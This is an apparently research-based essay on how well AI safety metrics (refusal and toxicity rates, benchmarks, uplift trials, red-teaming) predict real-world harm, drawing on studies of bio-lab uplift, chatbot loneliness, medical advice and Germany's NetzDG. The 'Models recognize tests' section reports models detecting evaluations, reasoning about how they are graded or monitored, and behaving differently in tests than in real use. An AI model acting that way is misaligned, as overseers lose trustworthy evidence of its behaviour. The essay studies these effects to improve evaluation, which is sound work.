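The method works much less well for behavior that involves tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors for six such behaviors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages and few resembled the long tasks people now give to agents.

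Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This suggests both methods measure something in common, perhaps just general quality. It does not show that either method predicts how the other companies' models behave in real use, because the study included no live traffic from those companies. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might favor responses that follow OpenAI's policies.

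An outside evaluator can reasonably use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a chatbot's failures are, but the errors in those estimates are too large to confirm a claim that some failure has become 20% rarer.

### Test prompts differ from real requests

The percentages on Challenging Prompts are far higher than the rates in real use because OpenAI built the benchmark from difficult cases. If the ratio between the two stayed the same, a developer could estimate the real rate by dividing each test score by a fixed number.

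However, the ratio of the test failure rate to the real rate differs between models. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the relevant test prompts and in 0.038% of real replies, a ratio of about 420. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 2.1% and 0.018%, a ratio of about 120. The test failure rate fell by a factor of more than seven from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the real rate fell by only about half.

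Williams and colleagues tried to learn the conversion from past models. For each behavior, they fitted the equation

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. For nonviolent wrongdoing it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this is a weak test of the idea. But developers replace their models and tests so often that they may never have many more.

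Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the wording and meaning of prompts in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real requests.

Some of this difference is deliberate, because most people don't ask chatbots for malware. Benchmark prompts could differ from ordinary requests and still resemble real attacks. Kaur could not check whether they do, because she knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

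### Models recognize tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a prompt that looked like an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

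This experiment did not include refusal or toxicity benchmarks. The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and research questions. A one-line request for bomb instructions is probably also easy to recognize as a test, but the study doesn't show that. Challenging Prompts may be harder to recognize because they come from real conversations.

Recognizing a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. In the tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of these test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

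Training can encourage this reasoning even when nobody intends it. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, as it trained its o3 model to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, before any safety training. This may be because thinking about grading helps a model score well.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it detects a test.

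The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain why. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and wrong descriptions.

The purpose of a refusal benchmark is easy to guess, so recognizing the test would more likely inflate a model's score than reduce it. But this is an inference from a study of agents, and the size of any effect on refusal scores is unknown. A tester could measure the effect by rewriting harmful requests from real conversations in the style of a benchmark and comparing refusal rates on the two versions.

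### Some harms are much more common than others

A benchmark may contain as many prompts about self-harm as about sexual content, even if users ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues adjust for this with a simple calculation:

expected rate of bad responses = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat. The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were as follows.

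| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat | Expected bad responses per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |

GPT-4o refused requests about violence and about sexual content at almost the same rate, but the expected number of bad responses is about seven times as high for sexual content because users ask for it much more often.

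This weighting can change which of two models is better overall, though not which is better within a category. Claude 3 Opus had a higher overall refusal rate on AIR 2024 than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku (84.4% versus 82.7%), but Haiku refused more of the requests for sexual content (80.6% versus 68.8%). Adding up the four categories gives about 2,000 expected bad responses per 100,000 requests for Opus and 1,280 for Haiku.

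Such a total does not reflect severity. Self-harm adds almost nothing to either total but may well account for most of the serious injuries. Anyone who uses such a total to choose a model should therefore weight the categories by severity or report them separately.

The formula also assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on benchmark prompts in the same category, which seems unlikely. In OpenAI's live data for the GPT-5 series, the rate of bad responses for sexual content was between 53 and 110 per 100,000 replies, far below the 2,965 in the table. The comparison is loose because the table's figure is for GPT-4o, an older model, and the two sources define bad responses differently. But benchmark prompts are probably harder than typical requests, and AIR 2024 doesn't count ambiguous responses as refusals, so the formula counts them as failures. Yu and colleagues offer the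 figures as an illustration, not as precise estimates.

### What a test with no failures can establish

Developers sometimes report that a model produced no harmful responses at all in a test. If the prompts are independent and a model fails each one with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

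upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that has no failures on it probably fails on less than 0.57% of similar prompts, or about 1 in 174. The test is useful for detecting a model that fails once in 20 prompts, but it can't reliably detect one that fails once in 1,000, because that model would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur calculated the chance of a clean result for several failure rates and test sizes. The largest benchmark she reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

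| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test with no failures is useful evidence when failures are fairly common. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails 1% of the time or only 0.5%. No failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3, and a single failure would be stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean result is for the lower one.

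Comparing two models takes more prompts than estimating an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, a tester needs about 4,670 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance of detecting that fall is 23%.

These calculations treat prompts as independent, but benchmark makers often write many variations on one template. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 1.9. AdvBench would then be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would roughly double to 1.1%.

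Testers also need to state what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would care about the percentage of responses that were harmful.

Red-teaming can sometimes provide stronger evidence than adding more prompts to a benchmark. Suppose a skilled red team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

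But the team's failure to break the new model is evidence of safety only if the team succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. If it can break 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety. To estimate its success rate against unsafe models, the team should first attack a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers almost never report doing this. The whole attack counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones.

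### Why a larger test is not enough

Passing every test prompt puts no limit on a model's failure rate in real use unless we know how the test prompts relate to real requests. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but helps with every one in Welsh. It would pass a benchmark of a million harmful English requests without a single failure. If 30% of real harmful requests are in Welsh and the rest are in English, its real failure rate is 30%, and another million English prompts would not reveal it.

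The missing piece is an assumption about how real requests differ from the test. One useful version is that no kind of request is more than k times as common in real use as in the test. Then

real failure rate ≤ k × test failure rate.

If k is 10, a clean AdvBench result puts an upper bound of about 5.7% on the real failure rate, instead of 0.57%. No value of k is large enough in the Welsh example, because the test contains no Welsh.

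Random sampling from real conversations, the main strength of deployment simulation, is the most direct way to justify such an assumption. The developer still has to assume that next month's requests will resemble last month's. That is often reasonable for ordinary use, but a model with new abilities may attract new kinds of requests.

The assumption is much harder to defend for deliberate attacks, because attackers adapt. If they discover that the model helps with harmful requests written in Welsh, such requests could become the most common kind even if they were almost absent from past traffic. Kaur argues that a public collection of real attacks would be more valuable than larger benchmarks. It would at least show testers which kinds of attack their prompts leave out, though they would have to keep updating it as attackers changed their methods.

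## Checking whether model behavior changes what happens to people

Even if live data confirm that a new model gives bad responses less often than the old one, whether anyone is better off depends on what people would have done with those responses. A would-be attacker, for example, might have misunderstood the instructions or found the same ones with a search engine. A developer's logs don't show this, so someone has to study people, ideally by randomly assigning them to use different models or no model.

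Safety testers seldom check whether a model's behavior changes what happens to people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) points out that the people in safety tests mostly rate a model's output and rarely try to use that output. Researchers have now run large randomized trials on laboratory work, loneliness and medical advice. But these trials varied whether people had a model or how they talked with it, not how often it refused, so they test the link between refusals and harm only indirectly.

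### Uplift trials

For deliberate misuse, the usual design is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. Uplift is how much the model adds to what people can do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it with a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it.

If 10% of people complete a task with the model and 5% complete it without, U is 2. Vaccaro's team also recommends testing the model on its own to show whether the people contributed anything or only passed on the model's answers.

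The ratio also limits what refusals could achieve. A model that refuses everything leaves people with their ordinary tools, so it can't prevent the successes they would have had with those tools anyway. The share of successes it can prevent is at most

1 − 1 ÷ U.

If U is 2, refusing every request would prevent half of the successes, and if U is 1.2, it would prevent a sixth. The true share would be lower if some people switched to another model, and higher if some attempted the task only because they had a model to help.

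Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a safer task that needs similar skills, and this task is itself a surrogate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that the safer task predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25, meaning it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. This threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, well below the 0.85 that Wallach's team set for medical surrogates.

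### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

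The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who scored the results did not know which participants had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

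Models seemed to help modestly. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If that is right, refusing every request would have prevented about 30% of successes on such a task. The figure would be 62% at the top of the interval and zero at the bottom.

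The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They can be more confident that there was no very large effect, because both intervals exclude fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a level that would raise safety concerns.

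The result also applies to a narrow situation. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the full work and combine the tasks without this help, so completing the tasks is far from causing harm. But an attacker might know more biology than the participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

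### What question-based tests had suggested

Tests of the models' knowledge had pointed to a larger effect. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on questions, coding tasks and other computer-based work in biology. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That ratio is well above the top of the range for the laboratory tasks, though the two aren't strictly comparable because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in a laboratory.

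*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares other uplift studies. In one, Claude Opus 4 raised performance 2.53-fold and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised it 1.7-fold. In the laboratory trial, people with access to both models completed the core tasks no more often than people without them. Two earlier laboratory studies had only 8 and 10 participants, too few to reveal much.

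Experts also expected models to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters among them had a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
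| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

One explanation for the gap is that written advice can't teach manual skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Another explanation is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they reanalyzed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Knowledge tests had therefore overestimated how well the models would answer novices' questions, which is a separate problem from whether novices could carry out the answers. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 trial may understate what a novice could do with a current model.

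A later trial does not settle this, because it involved no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, November 2026) describes a small study of whether Reflection's new model, Beam, would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, would. Reflection scored the plans on 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The study covered only one virus, and its results were not statistically significant. Its comparison is still useful because it shows what the release adds to the models people can already use. A comparison with a search engine would instead show what AI adds in general. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

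Uplift is one step closer to harm than a refusal rate. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a refusal benchmark for biology, describes uplift studies as a direct test of the threats that safeguards are meant to address. But even a precise estimate of uplift does not show how many attacks would follow. Parry's team asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. These are opinions about an event that may never happen, but no experiment could measure how much uplift in the laboratory changes the risk of an outbreak.

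### Chatbots and loneliness

Harm to users is easier to study because the people who use the model are also the ones who may be harmed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or impersonal). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

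After adjusting for the time people spent chatting, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. People with personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent. The effects on loneliness were very small. The coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.04 in size on a scale from 1 to 4, while loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77.

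Adjusting for time spent chatting also makes these comparisons less reliable. The type of chatbot affected how long people chatted, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. A person who chats for six minutes by text may differ in other ways from one who does so by voice, so comparing people with equal chatting times partly undoes the randomization.

People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use, just as the kidney researchers did not assign patients a hematocrit. Someone whose month went badly might have felt lonelier and therefore chatted more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study but could not rule this out.

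The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain the drop. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) uses a stronger design, in which researchers randomly assigned people to the companion chatbot Replika or to an activity without AI.

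Fang's trial did not vary refusals or toxicity, so it can't show whether improving either score helps users. It does suggest that both scores could miss the harm of users becoming dependent on a model. A neutral voice and a warm one could get the same toxicity score and refuse the same requests, yet lead to different levels of dependence.

The trial also provides little evidence about self-harm, because it did not select people at risk and measured none of the most important outcomes. Developers could study those outcomes during a gradual release by randomly choosing which consenting users get the new model first. They would not have to give anyone a model they believed was worse than the current one.

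### When good answers don't help

A University of Oxford trial shows how much can change between a model's output and a person's decision, although it concerns the accuracy of medical advice, not refusals. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Doctors had written ten of these cases and agreed on the right course of action for each. The participants, who were not ill themselves, had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

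The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of the last group was a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

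Bean and colleagues then read the conversations to find where the information had been lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in participants' answers (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

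Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. More of it occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

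The models also rank differently in each row of the table. Command R+ was the least accurate when tested alone, the most likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation, and the least helpful to its users. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but these results give no reason to trust a ranking based on testing the models alone.

The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were also largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When an AI model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not show which cases real people would find hard. Developers who test safety with simulated users, as OpenAI does for long conversations about self-harm, could have the same problem.

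The percentages may not apply to a current product, because the models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions. People with real symptoms might also try harder than volunteers who were paid £2.25. But the trial shows that we can't infer a good outcome from accurate output alone, even when the user wants the model to help.

If people often fail to use good medical advice, some will also fail to use good advice on hacking. Such failures could protect the public, but they also mean that preventing a harmful response prevents less harm than its content suggests. This is less reassuring for self-harm, because a user needs no skill to act on a reply that encourages suicide.

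### Germany's law against online hate

Toxicity scores raise a different question because toxic text can hurt its reader and may also lead to violence. The closest evidence on violence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017. It allowed fines of up to €50 million for large social media companies that failed to remove hateful posts promptly after users reported them.

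Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied the law with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares a group that a change should affect strongly with one that it should affect less:

effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group.

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as national news, cancels out. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

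The researchers first collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee" and scored them with Perspective. After the law, tweets from the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic relative to other users' tweets, and tweets from followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) became 5% less toxic relative to others.

The 5% figure is probably safer to rely on than the 19%. People selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely later even if nothing has changed, which could account for part of the 19%. The researchers identified AfD followers by the account they followed, not by their toxicity. Both figures cover only tweets that were still online when the team collected them, so they reflect both the removal of hateful posts and any change in what people wrote.

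The researchers then examined 10,080 recorded incidents against refugees, most of them damage to refugees' homes. They measured exposure to far-right social media in nearly 4,500 municipalities by the number of AfD Facebook followers per resident. After the law, if one municipality's exposure was a standard deviation higher than another's, its anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% relative to the other's.

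That percentage is approximate, because most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter and the researchers therefore used a transformed count. The direction of the effect is better supported. Towns with high and low exposure had followed similar trends before the law. After the law, hate crimes rose in places with more AfD voters, once the researchers accounted for Facebook followers, whereas a general decline in far-right feeling would probably have reduced crime in those places too.

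The 1% compares towns with each other, so it does not measure the law's effect on Germany as a whole. To estimate the national effect, the team built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of 21 other countries. Its hate crime rate had closely matched Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this comparison predicted (p = 0.045). Lithuania alone made up 55% of the weighted average, which is a concern, but the result was similar without it. Using the same method, the team found no effect on homicides, which the law should not have changed.

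### Whether toxicity was the cause

The researchers used a German survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018 to test whether less toxic posts made people less hostile and therefore less violent. Attitudes toward refugees did not improve among social media users compared with non-users. This was also true among AfD supporters.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that the law made attacks harder to organize. Potential attackers can use social media to find each other and learn who else is willing to act. If this matters, moderation should affect attacks by groups more than attacks by individuals, and the estimated effect was twice as large for groups.

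This evidence is suggestive but weak. The team could determine the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. The estimates also measure absolute declines, and group attacks were more common in the data, so the percentage decline may have been no larger for group attacks than for attacks by individuals.

If coordination was the mechanism, toxicity may have been a marker of the risk and not a cause, like the CD4 count in pregnant women with HIV. Hateful posts and organizing for violence would have appeared in the same places, so moderation would have disrupted both. The toxicity score would then have fallen alongside the crimes even if the politer wording protected no one.

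*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, which would lower toxicity while distorting debate less. But a softened post could still include a time and place to meet. If hateful posts lead to violence by helping people coordinate, softening them could improve the toxicity score as much as the NetzDG did without reducing violence.

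The survey does not rule out a direct effect of toxic language. Threats might embolden people who already hate refugees without changing anyone's opinion. Measured threatening language on Twitter also fell after the law, and Müller and Schwarz argue that online hate affects behavior and does not merely reflect existing tensions. But the NetzDG is one intervention in one country, and it would take many interventions to establish how reliably a fall in toxicity predicts a fall in violence.

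### Experiments that hide toxic posts

Field experiments can isolate the effect of reading toxic posts because researchers can change what each person sees, usually with a browser extension that edits their feed, and leave the rest of the platform alone. Jiménez Durán and colleagues summarize one such 2022 experiment, in which hiding toxic content reduced several measures of social media use. Participants who saw less toxic content also became less likely to post it. Seeing toxic posts therefore seems to be part of why people write them, so removing one may prevent others.

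*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) changed the position of hostile partisan posts in people's feeds on X, which affected how participants felt about their political opponents. This is evidence that exposure can change feelings, which the NetzDG study did not find. The two results can both be right, because the experiment changed people's own feeds and measured their feelings about political opponents, while the German survey compared broad groups two years apart and asked about refugees.

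*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ways of reordering, removing or adding posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. These losses can bias the results if people quit some feeds more often than others. Those who stay may also be unusually tolerant of a changed feed.

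These experiments measure platform use, posting and feelings. They provide stronger evidence about cause and effect than the German study does, but weaker evidence about serious harm. An experiment with several thousand people is far too small to detect a change in hate crimes, and changing the feeds of a few potential attackers would not stop the others from organizing.

### From people's posts to a model's text

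A chatbot's insult and a neighbor's online insult can get the same toxicity score, but they have different effects. The neighbor's post reveals a real person's hostility and may signal to others that they would not be alone in an attack. A chatbot's private reply reaches one user and reveals nothing about the neighbors. If the NetzDG reduced violence by disrupting coordination, making private chatbot replies less toxic would not reduce violence in the same way.

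Less toxic output could protect users from being insulted by a chatbot. An insult may be easier to shrug off when it comes from a machine, but it might hurt more if the user has become attached to the chatbot. The social media studies can't show whether either is true, because their participants read posts by people.

The German evidence is more relevant when people post text that a model wrote for them. Even then, a refusal differs from moderation because the user can still write the insult themselves, whereas the NetzDG led platforms to remove hateful posts regardless of who wrote them. Few people need help writing an insult, so a model probably adds almost nothing for a single post. It could help much more when someone wants thousands of different messages, or convincing ones in a foreign language.

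Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning some online forums a chatbot with an abuse filter and others the same chatbot without it. They would have to randomize whole forums rather than individual users, because the people at risk are the other members, who would otherwise read posts from both groups. The outcome could be the number of members who stop posting because of abuse, as in the earlier harassment example. If toxicity scores fell in the filtered forums but just as many members left, the developer would know the score was a poor surrogate for this harm.

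## Counting displaced harm and harm caused by safeguards

A trial that measures harm from only one chatbot can miss harm from users who switch to another. If forum members blocked by an abuse filter write their insults with a different chatbot, the harm is displaced and the forum receives just as much abuse. Safeguards can also cause harm, mainly by denying help to people who need it. To estimate whether a safeguard reduced harm overall, a developer has to subtract the displaced harm and the harm caused by the safeguard from the reduction measured in the trial.

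### How displacement shrinks a gain

In this invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, each from a different person. The old version refused 600 of them and the new version refuses 900, so the number of people the model helps falls from 400 to 100. But 70% of the 300 newly refused people get equally good help elsewhere, so the new version prevents 90 assisted attempts, not 300.

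The improvement looks even smaller as a share of all assisted attempts if, for example, 70% of the people the old version refused also found help elsewhere.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Helped by this model | 400 | 100 |
| Refused, then helped elsewhere | 420 | 630 |
| All assisted attempts | 820 | 730 |

Harmful help from this model has fallen by 75%, but harmful help from all sources has fallen by only 11%. A developer could truthfully publish the 75% figure, and most readers would mistake it for the reduction across all sources.

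The general formula is

attempts prevented = newly refused people × (1 − s),

where s is the share who find equal help elsewhere. This share depends on other developers as well as on the model. If they all added similar safeguards and s fell to 20%, the same 300 refusals would prevent 240 attempts. If someone released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the 300 refusals might prevent almost none.

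### Ways to measure displacement

A developer that bans an account can check whether the same person returns, for example by looking for the same payment card. If other developers cooperated, it could look for that person on their services too. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

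Researchers could also study the first step of displacement by giving volunteers a harmless task that a model has been set to refuse, then recording whether they give up, reword the request or open another chatbot. This would show how easily ordinary people switch, though a determined criminal would probably try harder.

Developers could estimate how many harmful requests move to other models by counting such requests on several services before and after one of them tightens its safeguards. As in the NetzDG study, they would need a comparison group, such as similar requests that the new safeguard doesn't cover. Resold access complicates the count because a reseller's customers may be using the same model that refused them, through someone else's account, so the developer could mistake displaced requests for new demand.

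A total count includes attacks by every route, but it is noisy and also changes for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. In the invented example, assisted attempts fall from 820 to 730. If investigators discover one in ten, they see a fall from 82 to 73, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

### What attackers use now

The clearest recent evidence that attackers have other options comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), a blog post by three officials at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published on November 24, 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the officials had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing an organization's defenses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

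*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. They said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. They also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen.

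In Johnson's article, Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said many attackers do well enough with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that they can start a new session if the model refuses. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, an AI agent needed only rudimentary instructions and about 90 minutes to find and exploit a weakness.

This evidence shows that attackers use alternatives to the leading companies' monitored services. It does not show that they switched because a model refused them, since they may have chosen open models for the price. The NCSC's post therefore doesn't establish a value for s, though it makes a value near zero hard to believe for routine hacking.

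Models also differ greatly in what they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology requests that any safe model should decline, making each request five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, while three refused only once. Someone refused by one model can therefore find another that complies, although the test did not measure whether the answers would have been useful.

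### Why a worse alternative still prevents harm

Refusals usually hinder even the people who go to another model, because they lose time, may pay more and may get worse help. Suppose the 210 people who went elsewhere in the invented example got help that was only half as likely to lead to harm. The refusals would then prevent as much harm as stopping 195 attempts, not 90. The NCSC's account gives this view some support, because if lower costs help explain the rise in attacks, higher costs should deter some of them.

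Researchers in other fields have measured what happens after someone blocks a route to harm. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit in a particular place. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and a drop in crime beyond the target area in 27%. Where crime moved to nearby areas, it tended to rise there by less than it had fallen in the target area.

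*The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) examines the removal of carbon monoxide from household gas. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Annual suicides fell by about a third over the same period, from 5,714 to 3,693, so most people at risk do not seem to have switched to another method.

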